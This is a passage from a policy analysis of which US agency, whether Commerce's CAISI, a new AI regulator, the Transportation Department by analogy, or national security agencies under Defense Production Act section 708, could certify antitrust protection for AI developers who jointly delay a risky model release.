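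The center does this on a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

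Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. In November the center still had no permanent head.

Congress has never formally authorized the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary changed its name and mission without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could do the same.

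### A supporting role in pre-release review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Commerce contributes through NIST to a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack capabilities. But under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the system covers. The order creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

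If Commerce certified the example agreement, two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. CAISI might find that a model crosses the agreement's threshold, while the NSA, using classified tests, finds that it falls below the government's own threshold. The developers would then be holding back a model that the government did not consider dangerous enough to review.

The White House has also become more involved in the center's daily work. In the spring Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI with him, and by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, quoted no named official, but an unnamed White House source blamed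 coordination problems with Commerce. On November 8 an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity. Critics told the AP they feared the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money.

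### Bills to write the center into law

Several bills would give CAISI a statutory basis. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed giving CAISI $100 million a year for three years.

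H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has moved furthest of the bills. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in late June. The June 16 draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would provide $20 million a year and let the center hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, at salaries as high as the vice president's. The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the funding insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

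Two clauses matter more for certification than the money. The bill would give the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It would also forbid any federal, state or local government to use information that a developer gives the center "to regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information. If Commerce refused a certificate because of a CAISI test, the applicant could argue that the department had used its information to regulate it. Commerce would reply that withholding an exemption only leaves a company subject to the ordinary antitrust laws. Congress could settle the question in a sentence, but it would first have to decide whether it wanted the center to have this kind of power.

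By mid-September the House had not taken up the bill. Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If that fails, it will lapse in January along with the CATS Act.

### Whether a claimed risk is real

The best argument for Commerce is that it could check developers' claims by having CAISI run their models. The Antitrust Division and the FTC would have to rely on reports that the applicants wrote or paid for.

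In the break-even example, the experts' estimates of 2% and 10% fell on either side of the 5% needed for approval. Suppose each expert had reached their estimate by multiplying two guesses: the chance that criminals get past the model's safeguards, and the chance that they then carry out the attack. These figures are invented too.

| | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Chance of an attack after that | Chance of the attack |
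|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Second expert | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Here the experts disagree only about the safeguards, so CAISI's testers could settle much of the dispute by trying to break them. If they succeeded in an afternoon, the first expert would have to raise the estimate toward 10%, and the agreement would probably pass. But the first expert might have reached 2% by accepting the 50% figure and estimating a 4% chance of an attack after that. Then the dispute would be about what criminals intend, which no laboratory test would resolve.

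CAISI also tests models that are already on the market, including several from China. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. By comparing those results with the applicants' models, the center could estimate how much capability a 90-day delay would keep out of criminals' hands. It could also retest the applicants' models after repairs to see whether the developers had used the time.

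Commerce would be much less help on competition. It employs many economists, but they mostly measure trade and output and do not investigate cartels. A CAISI engineer could establish that a model is dangerous and still miss a commercial motive for delaying its release.

### Refusing the companies that grant access

CAISI depends on the goodwill of the firms it would be judging. If it tested a model, concluded that the danger was exaggerated, and refused the certificate, the developer could share its next model later, share a more restricted version, or stop sharing altogether. CAISI could not order it to do otherwise. Under H.R. 9363, the center would also need the developer's consent to publish what the developer had already given it.

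An obvious remedy is to make access a condition of applying, so that a company that withheld its model could not get a certificate. That would work reasonably well for the three applicants. But the certifier would also have to judge whether rivals outside the agreement would catch up during the delay, and those rivals would have no application to lose. A smaller developer of closed models that thought the shared test was designed to exclude it would have every reason to stop cooperating with the agency that had approved it. (Open-weight developers could not retaliate in this way, because CAISI can download their models.)

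How serious this danger is remains a guess, since CAISI has never had anything of comparable value to refuse. Leniency is more likely than an open break, because staff who need a company's next model for their main job would tend to give it the benefit of the doubt on certification. By August OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the AP. It could have done so because it wants competent testing or because it prefers a voluntary tester to a regulator, and it might withdraw that support if the center refused to certify an agreement.

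The evidence on secrecy is less clear. The AP reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The center had evidently not stopped altogether, since NIST's list of updates includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and a later guide to handling incidents in AI training. But smaller developers would want to see its results on American models, and publications about Chinese ones would not help them challenge a certificate.

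### The export certificates

The Commerce Department already grants one form of antitrust protection. Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, competitors that want to sell abroad together can apply to the secretary of commerce for a certificate of review, which protects the joint conduct it describes. Northwest Fruit Exporters, an association that ships cherries and apples, has held one since the 1980s.

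Commerce sends a copy of each application to the Attorney General and, within ten days, publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must decide within 90 days of receiving the application, and it may issue a certificate only if the Attorney General concurs. An applicant with an urgent deadline can ask for a faster decision, but Commerce cannot decide sooner than 30 days after the notice. Anyone harmed by the decision has 30 days to challenge it in court.

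The applicant has to meet four conditions, all of them about competition. The example agreement would fail the first and doesn't fit the last.

| Condition for an export certificate | The example agreement |
|---|---|
| No substantial reduction of competition within the United States, and no substantial restraint on a competitor's exports | Fails, because three leading developers would withhold products from American buyers |
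| No unreasonable effect on US prices for the same kind of product | Doubtful, because older models would face no better ones from the same firms for up to 90 days |
| No unfair methods of competition against rival exporters | Probably meets it, unless the shared test shuts rivals out |
| No conduct likely to bring the exported goods back for sale in the United States | Doesn't fit, because the developers sell the same models at home |

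A certificate gives its holder strong protection. As long as the holder follows the certificate's terms, neither the federal government nor a state can prosecute or sue the holder under the antitrust laws for the certified conduct, except that the Attorney General may seek an injunction against clear and irreparable harm to the national interest. An injured private party can still sue by claiming that the conduct fails the four conditions, but the court presumes that the conduct meets them. A winning plaintiff collects actual damages, not triple damages, and a losing plaintiff pays the holder's legal costs. A refusal to certify can't be used as evidence in an antitrust case, which would reassure AI developers who are afraid to apply.

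Commerce has issued only a few certificates a year since the program began in 1983, somewhere in the low hundreds in total.

The export certificates show that Commerce can run a certification program with a deadline and public notice, but they offer almost no evidence about whether the department can weigh safety against competition. Congress had already decided that exports were desirable, so officials have not had to ask whether a particular export was worth some loss of competition. Much of any harm from export agreements also falls on buyers abroad, whereas harm from the example agreement would fall on Americans.

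The statute also lists the certificates among Commerce's export promotion duties and authorizes the secretary to help companies apply for them. An agency that helps companies apply is poorly placed to turn them down. The statute makes up for this by requiring the Attorney General's concurrence, so Commerce has never been able to grant an antitrust exemption alone, even for exports such as fruit.

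### A department that promotes American business

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists promoting exports and ensuring that American businesses can compete on a level playing field among the department's functions. Stigler's theory would predict that such a department comes to serve the firms it helps. But if the three leading developers proposed a coordinated delay, they would want approval, while the companies that buy their models and people worried about China's progress would want the new models sooner. A secretary could justify siding with either group as promoting industry.

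Commerce's 2026 record on AI exports is better evidence than its mission statement. The department administers export controls, which limit what Americans may sell or transfer to foreigners. Just Security reports that the executive branch, worried about what Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could do, placed both under export controls for 18 days. That kept them off the market for a fifth as long as the longest wait in the example agreement. The government was evidently willing to stop a leading American developer, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that industry has captured the department.

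The same power to control exports would make developers wary of applying to Commerce. As at the FTC, an application could be used against the company that sent it. Commerce could treat the evidence of danger as grounds for an export control, and the companies would no longer decide when the wait ended.

Chip exports are a more worrying precedent. Like a certificate, a chip export license lets a company do something the rules otherwise forbid, and the company supplies much of the evidence. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists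 as Chinese military companies.

Commerce's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, has also drawn criticism. Commerce agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

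None of this proves corruption. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and transferring a smuggling case to prosecutors can be routine. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and in November Commerce tightened its rules and put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. CAISI had no known part in the licenses, which a different office handles. But a competitor of the three developers would still have reason to worry, because if Congress gave the secretary the power to certify, the same official would be responsible for both the AI certificates and the chip approvals. The president can fire the secretary at will, as well as the heads of the two antitrust agencies, so the risk that a president would use certificates in deals with companies extends well beyond Commerce.

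### If CAISI supplied only the technical finding

Supporters of CAISI can answer most of these objections by proposing that it only advise the certifier, as it could advise the Antitrust Division. CAISI would then not judge prices or motives or sign certificates, so no one would have to trust the department to strike a balance it has never had to strike before.

This would protect the center's relationship with developers less than it seems to. If CAISI reported that a model could not break into the simulated network, no certifier would approve the delay, and the developers would know that CAISI's report was the reason. The center would gain more by reporting measurements instead of a verdict, for instance that testers got past the safeguards in three of 20 attempts, and leaving the certifier to decide whether that was dangerous enough to justify the delay. Developers would find it harder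 to resent a measurement than a refusal, and CAISI already produces this kind of result.

The finding would need its own legal basis, because the ban in H.R. 9363 on using developers' information to regulate them could keep CAISI's results from the certifier or give a rejected applicant grounds to sue. It would also need more money. CAISI, which tests models on $10 million a year, could not promise a full evaluation of three rival models in a week or two, and a late report would be useless for a 90-day delay.

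Political pressure is harder to remove by limiting Commerce to reporting test results, because a report that is too mild or too alarming can decide a case as surely as the certification itself. Congress could require the scientists who ran the tests to sign the report and send it to the certifier and the applicants on the same day, before the White House could edit it. For that to work, the scientists' managers would have to stay at Commerce, and the administration has been planning to move three of them out.

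## Should a new AI regulator certify?

The Commerce Department's main weakness as a certifier is that its testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Congress could avoid this dependence by creating a regulator that can demand access to models. Lawmakers have proposed several such bodies since 2023. None would be responsible for approving agreements between developers, but the bills show whom Congress might trust to run an AI regulator and what it would let that person refuse.

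### The designs so far

The *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, proposed by Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, would have created a commission to regulate large digital platforms. The president would have nominated the commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Companies that ran dominant platforms would have needed a license, which the commission could revoke. The bill would also have amended the Clayton Act, one of the main antitrust statutes, and its part on antitrust review covered abuse of dominance, conflicts of interest and acquisitions. But that part would have tightened competition law, and a frontier developer would have needed a license only if it also ran a dominant platform.

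In December 2024, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, and four colleagues proposed a bill aimed directly at frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, led by an official nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Developers would have run a test designed by the office and submitted the results, and the office would have had to finish any review within 90 days. It could have blocked a model's release if the developer had not done enough to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. The developer could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary, with up to 90 days for each. The provisions on the office do not mention antitrust. Both bills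 lapsed in January 2025.

The most developed design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security to write the rules and license private "independent verification organizations". Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one of these verifiers and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The summary lists no antitrust provision.

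Trahan released an outline of a new version on November 19. It would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions an antitrust exemption or a different way of choosing the under secretary.

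Two other proposals would use existing departments. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate frontier models. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes serious erosion of competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In November 2026 two House members proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The board would investigate major incidents but could not regulate anyone or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

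| Design | Who chooses its leaders | What it could refuse or stop | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren–Graham commission, 2023 | President, with Senate consent | A license to run a dominant platform | Tightens the rules for platforms |
| AI Safety Review Office, 2024 | President, with Senate consent | Release of a model with poorly controlled weapons or cyber risks | Not mentioned in the office's powers |
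| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Commerce secretary | A verifier's license; in an emergency, the secretary could halt a model | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Energy Department evaluations, 2025 | Existing department | A model whose developer skips the evaluation | Counts harm to competition as an AI risk |
| Investigations board, 2026 | Members to be chosen under rules in the bill | Nothing | None reported |

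### Licensing, auditing and certifying in one office

If Congress added certification to the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would already have incident reports from the three developers in the example agreement when they applied, and each developer's verifier would have firsthand knowledge of its model's safeguards. The office could compare the application with what the companies had reported before they wanted an exemption. The Antitrust Division would first see this evidence in a file the applicants had prepared.

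The verifiers would also have practice in something close to the break-even calculation. The bill requires them to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Most of the hypothetical $3 billion cost of the example delay is the benefit customers would have gotten from the new models, so a verifier would already have an estimate of that benefit. But the verifier would not have studied how prices change when three rivals delay together.

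A regulator that can stop a model may not need to certify anything, because developers that hold back their models under an order need no exemption. The order could also reach a fourth developer that had refused to join the agreement. But an emergency order requires a present or impending risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. An official who put the chance of an attack between 2% and 10% might not be able to find that such a risk existed. Certification would be useful at this earlier, less certain stage. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

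### A slow start and a small circle

A new regulator would not be ready soon. The 2024 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to open the office and a year to design the test and write the regulations. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its main rules. However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the under secretary's position is based on only one line in the definitions. The FRONTIER Act provides no budget or special authority to hire experts, and very little power to charge fees.

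Even with funding, these deadlines are optimistic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over staff and rules from older agencies, but it still needed a year to open after Congress created it in July 2010. The Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. If an AI regulator also needed a year to open, the length of task that AI systems can complete would double three times in that year at the pace METR has measured.

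A new regulator would have to recruit its staff from people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers. The 2024 bill would have partly addressed this by requiring at least eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, to lend the office one or more employees for a year or longer. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to prove they are independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of that rule could disqualify most organizations able to do the work, while a loose one would let in firms staffed by former employees of the companies they check.

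Unlike the Antitrust Division, the office would also deal with the same few companies every week. It would depend on one industry for its budget, reputation and daily information, and Stigler expected regulatory capture under those conditions. His theory is general, but there is a more specific American precedent.

### The Transportation Department and airline immunity

Sections 41308 and 41309 of title 49 of the U.S. Code let the Transportation Department exempt agreements between US and foreign airlines from the antitrust laws. Airlines with immunity can set fares together, coordinate schedules and share revenue on international routes. Without immunity, their executives could go to prison for agreeing on fares.

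The airline statute makes the Transportation Department weigh competition against other goals, as an AI certifier would have to. The department must refuse an agreement that substantially reduces competition, unless the agreement meets a serious transportation need or brings important public benefits that no materially less anticompetitive alternative could achieve. Foreign policy counts as a benefit. Opponents must prove the loss of competition, and the airlines must prove the benefits. The department must invite comments from the Attorney General and the secretary of state, but it does not have to follow their advice. Under the export certificate program, the Attorney General has a veto.

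The department inherited this power in 1985 from the Civil Aeronautics Board, the licensing body that Stigler had criticized. For a few years it also ruled on airline mergers. In 1986 it approved Northwest's purchase of Republic and TWA's purchase of Ozark, although the Justice Department objected to both. Each deal joined the two largest airlines at a hub, Minneapolis for Northwest and St. Louis for TWA. In a 1990 study, the economist Severin Borenstein found that fares rose on routes affected by the Northwest merger but found no clear rise after TWA's. Authority over mergers passed to the Justice Department in 1989, while the Transportation Department kept its power over international agreements.

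The two departments disagreed again in 2009. In July 2008 Continental and its partners had asked the Transportation Department to let Continental join United, Lufthansa and Air Canada in their group with antitrust immunity, and the department tentatively agreed in April 2009. In late June the Justice Department argued that the airlines had not shown why they needed such broad immunity and that travelers would lose competition on routes that several of them flew. Two weeks later the Transportation Department approved most of the request but excluded a handful of overlapping routes. The Justice Department's comments probably helped bring about those exclusions but did not change the main decision.

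The department had its own reasons to approve applications, apart from serving the airlines, although the airlines got what they wanted either way. It used immunity to persuade other governments to sign "open skies" treaties, which remove official limits on routes and flights. The Netherlands signed in 1992, and Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM received the first modern grant a few months later. Officials who refused an application could lose a treaty they had worked for.

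The department has also turned down applications. It rejected one from six SkyTeam airlines, including Delta and Air France, in 2006, and tentatively rejected a venture between American and Qantas in 2016. Both groups reapplied and won approval, in 2008 and 2019. This record fits a regulator that generally favors cooperation but makes applicants work for approval.

### What happened to fares

Whether the approvals were mistakes depends partly on the passenger's route. Someone flying from Omaha to Florence may need two airlines. If each airline sets the price of its own leg, each adds a profit margin and ignores the passengers the other loses because of its high price. Airlines that set one joint price have a reason to drop the extra margin. On a nonstop route that both airlines fly, such as New York to Frankfurt, there is no second margin to remove, and immunity takes away a competitor.

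Early studies found that airline alliances greatly reduced fares for connecting passengers. Jan Brueckner and Tom Whalen estimated in 2000 that alliance partners charged about 25% less for connecting trips than airlines that did not cooperate. They found fares about 5% higher on overlapping routes between hubs, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2003 Brueckner estimated that antitrust immunity itself lowered connecting fares by 13% to 21%.

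William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, economists at the Justice Department, found less benefit from immunity when they studied later transatlantic fares. Nonstop passengers paid more on routes with fewer independent competitors, and partners with immunity did not count as independent. Connecting passengers paid no less on immunized alliances than on alliances without immunity. The Justice Department had lost the 2009 argument, which is a reason to read the study carefully. But part of its disagreement with the earlier research may come from the comparison, since it measured what immunity adds for airlines that already cooperate. If its findings are right, the Transportation Department gave up competition on the busiest routes for benefits that a weaker agreement could have provided.

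The example agreement resembles the New York–Frankfurt route more than the trip to Florence. The three developers sell rival models, and none of them supplies a part of another's product. Customers would gain nothing in price or quality to offset the wait, so the agreement could be justified only by the attack the delay might prevent.

### Ending an immunity

Delta and Aeromexico received five years of antitrust immunity in December 2016, on condition that they give up takeoff and landing slots at Mexico City and New York. The Mexican government later cut the number of flights at Mexico City's main airport and moved cargo airlines out. The Transportation Department considered this a breach of the two countries' air treaty and concluded that new competitors could no longer enter and challenge the partners. In January 2024, under President Biden, it proposed to end the immunity. In September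 2025, under President Trump, it ordered the airlines to stop coordinating prices and schedules by January 1, 2026.

The airlines challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Atlanta, arguing that the department was punishing them for a foreign government's conduct. In November 2025 the court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

Administrations of both parties wanted to end the arrangement, so the department was not too captured by the airlines to withdraw a favor. But it took twenty months to go from proposal to order, and a court then let the airlines continue past the deadline. A 90-day AI delay would be over before a regulator could finish the first step of revoking its exemption. The power to revoke would be more useful for a testing scheme lasting several years, but the developers, like Delta, would risk losing their certificate because of a dispute between governments.

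### Where AI differs

Airlines want immunity to sell more seats on better terms, and a department that promotes air travel tends to share that aim. An AI safety regulator would have a different bias. If it refused to approve a delay and the attack happened, everyone would blame it. Few customers would complain if it approved a needless delay, because they would be going without a product they had never seen. A cautious official would therefore lean toward approving the example agreement even without lobbying, and the three developers would also be asking for approval. The main objectors would be smaller developers and business customers, who would have no special claim on the regulator's attention.

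The resulting mistakes would be hard to detect. Economists can test the Transportation Department's decisions because it collects a 10% sample of airline tickets, and they still disagree about them after two decades. An AI regulator would have no comparable record of attacks that did not happen. The investigations board proposed in November could help a little by explaining the attacks that did happen, including any by models that had passed a shared test.

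In some respects the airline comparison is too harsh on an AI regulator. Several airline immunities have lasted for decades, long enough for the partners to merge much of their business, while the example agreement ends after 90 days. Congress could also require the regulator to publish its reasons and weigh the harm to excluded developers. But the airline statute already requires a similar weighing, and in 2009 the department did it and reached a conclusion that the government's competition experts rejected.

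### Could a new body be independent?

Before June 2026, Congress would probably have addressed these concerns with a bipartisan commission whose members the president could not fire at will. The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC now makes that design very doubtful for any agency that applies a statute to particular companies, as a certifier would. Congress could still require fixed terms, a balance of parties and Senate confirmation, but these would protect a new commission no better than they now protect the FTC.

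The FRONTIER Act would provide less than that. The commerce secretary could appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation and could presumably dismiss them. Congress could not fix this by making the under secretary's decisions final. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed superior must be able to review the decisions of officials appointed this way. A certificate from the under secretary would therefore in effect be the secretary's, with all of the Commerce Department's existing conflicts. A Senate-confirmed head, as in the 2024 bill, could make final decisions, but the president could still dismiss them at will.

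The bill's better protections are procedural. A developer subject to an emergency order could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Similar rules for certificates would let a smaller developer force the regulator to defend an approval, but Congress would have to give outsiders the right to sue, because the bill's hearing is for the developer that the order restricts.

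The president cannot fire the private verifiers, so their findings may be the most politically independent part of the design. The verifiers could not issue the certificates themselves. When the Supreme Court in 2025 upheld the use of a private nonprofit to run a telephone subsidy fund, it relied on the Federal Communications Commission's control of the decisions. But a verifier could send the regulator a signed report on a model, and the regulator would have to explain any disagreement with it.

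Each developer hires its own verifier, so a verifier might lose its contract if it told its client that a competitor's delay was unnecessary or that the client's repairs would not work. The bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict about dangerous models but no reason to question a delay, because no verifier would lose its license over a model that stayed off the market. If Congress wanted verifiers' advice on certificates, it could have the regulator assign one to each application and pay it from a common fee, so that applicants could not choose their own.

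## Should a national security agency certify?

A new AI regulator would probably take a year or more to set up. The national security agencies already exist, their staff can read classified evidence, and most of the risks that the CATS Act lists fall within their work. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, also lets them sponsor agreements among competitors, and it protects those agreements from antitrust suits when the government decides that national defense requires them.

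### The candidates and their work on AI

None of the security agencies regulates AI developers today.

| Body | Legal basis | Who leads it | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center, National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, part of the Defense Department, set it up in 2023 | The NSA's director, a military officer | Helps protect AI systems used in defense from theft and tampering |
| Defense Department | Statute | Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary | Buys and uses AI models |
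| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Congress created it in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security | A director whose post requires Senate confirmation | Collects reports of cyberattacks and warns other possible victims |
| Director of National Intelligence | Congress created the post in 2004 | Jay Clayton, since August 3, 2026 | Coordinates the intelligence agencies |
| Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement, with no statute behind it | Clayton and three other officials | Coordinates federal AI policy |

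President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, in a social media post, which ETV Bharat reproduces in *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, leads it with FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has no background in the technology industry.

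According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count began with the announcement, its report is due around February 1, 2027. The force is also chartered to seek better ways to respond to AI incidents "under existing authorities", so it could not exempt the example agreement from antitrust law. Its main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he would be reluctant to sponsor a delay.

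The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does work closer to the example agreement, as does Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and patch software flaws quickly. Their records could show how fast software makers repair flaws, which a certifier would need to know to judge whether 90 days is long enough. But industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. That law lapsed twice in the year before September 2026, and Congress then extended it only into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

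### What classified evidence could settle

Laboratory tests can show whether criminals could get past a model's safeguards, but not whether they would then attack anyone. Intelligence agencies routinely assess what adversaries intend.

In the break-even example, the delay was worth its cost only if the chance of an attack was above 5%. Suppose testers put the chance of getting past the safeguards at 50%, and let *q* be the chance of an attack after that. Then approval pays only when

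50% × *q* > 5%, or *q* > 10%.

An intercepted conversation in which a criminal group discussed waiting for the new model might raise *q* above 10%. Evidence that the group already had an equally good tool would count against the delay, because withholding the model would then prevent less harm. Intelligence would also help in assessing the government's most likely objection under the CATS Act, that a delay helps China, since much of what the government knows about unreleased Chinese models probably comes from spying.

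The NSA has a further advantage, because its director already decides which models the government should examine before release. If the NSA also certified agreements, developers would be less likely to hold back a model that the government did not consider dangerous.

Intelligence can miss threats, though, because analysts mostly follow foreign governments and established groups, and an attacker may not think of using a model until it is on sale. The security agencies also know little about competition between AI developers. The Defense Department has the most relevant experience, because it advises the antitrust agencies on mergers among its suppliers.

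### How section 708 works

The government has to begin the process for protection under section 708 (50 U.S.C. § 4558), and companies cannot apply for it. The president must first find that conditions exist that may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs. The president can delegate this power, but only to officials in posts that require Senate confirmation. A 2012 executive order has already delegated it.

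To sponsor the example agreement, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before talking to the three developers, and could not start those talks without the Attorney General's approval. The president can personally waive the ten-day wait, but only for an agreement made necessary by an event that has already damaged critical infrastructure, so a delay intended to prevent the first attack would not qualify.

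The secretary or a deputy would chair the meetings where the developers negotiate, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chairman would attend. The chair would announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least a week ahead, and anyone interested could submit written views. Smaller developers could attend unless the chair closed the meeting, for example to discuss classified information or trade secrets. The government would keep a full transcript and let the public read the parts that were not classified or commercially confidential.

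The agreement would take effect only after two officials approved it in writing. The secretary would certify that it was necessary for national defense and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, would have to publish a finding that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Here, the Attorney General would need to explain why a 30-day wait, or three separate decisions to wait, would not be enough.

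Neither official would have to compare the benefit with the harm, so a delay that did more harm than good could be certified, as it could under the CATS Act. The FTC chairman would have a right to be consulted but no veto. Consultation would be a weaker check if Clayton were the sponsor, because he and Ferguson co-lead the Super Intelligence Force.

During the agreement, a federal employee would attend the developers' meetings, and the developers would open their records to the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC. The participants would also have to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it. The makers of the three leading closed models might be representative of the closed-model segment, but an open-weight developer could object that the sponsor had defined the segment to exclude it.

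Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can end or change an agreement in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman. The companies then immediately lose protection for later conduct but keep it for what they have already done. This process is much faster than the Transportation Department's attempt to end Delta and Aeromexico's immunity. Agreements that aren't ended early expire after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat their findings.

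### What the companies would gain

A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The company must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, that it followed the rules, and that the sponsor actively supervised the arrangement. A plaintiff can overcome the defense by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

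This is a much safer position than the CATS Act would give. The bill requires an exclusive security purpose, so a company could lose its protection if an executive had mixed motives. Mixed motives would matter far less under section 708. Section 708 once required good faith as well, but Congress removed that condition in 1991.

The defense also covers what companies do while developing an agreement, if the government initiated the agreement and the companies followed the rules. This is close to the waiver for safety conversations that Dario Amodei asked for in September. The three developers could discuss a delay at government-chaired meetings without waiting for Congress, but they could not safely begin the delay until both officials had approved it.

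Another clause would also give a developer a defense to a breach-of-contract suit if, for example, it missed the date it had promised a customer its next model, mainly because of steps taken under the agreement during an emergency.

In return, the companies would have to accept close government supervision. Congress added many of the safeguards in 1975. According to a memo from President Ford's White House, held by the Ford Library Museum, they were meant to minimize the agreements' anticompetitive effects. The memo adds that the Attorney General and the FTC would be involved in every aspect of the program, even where antitrust was not at issue.

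### Medical supplies, uranium and AI models

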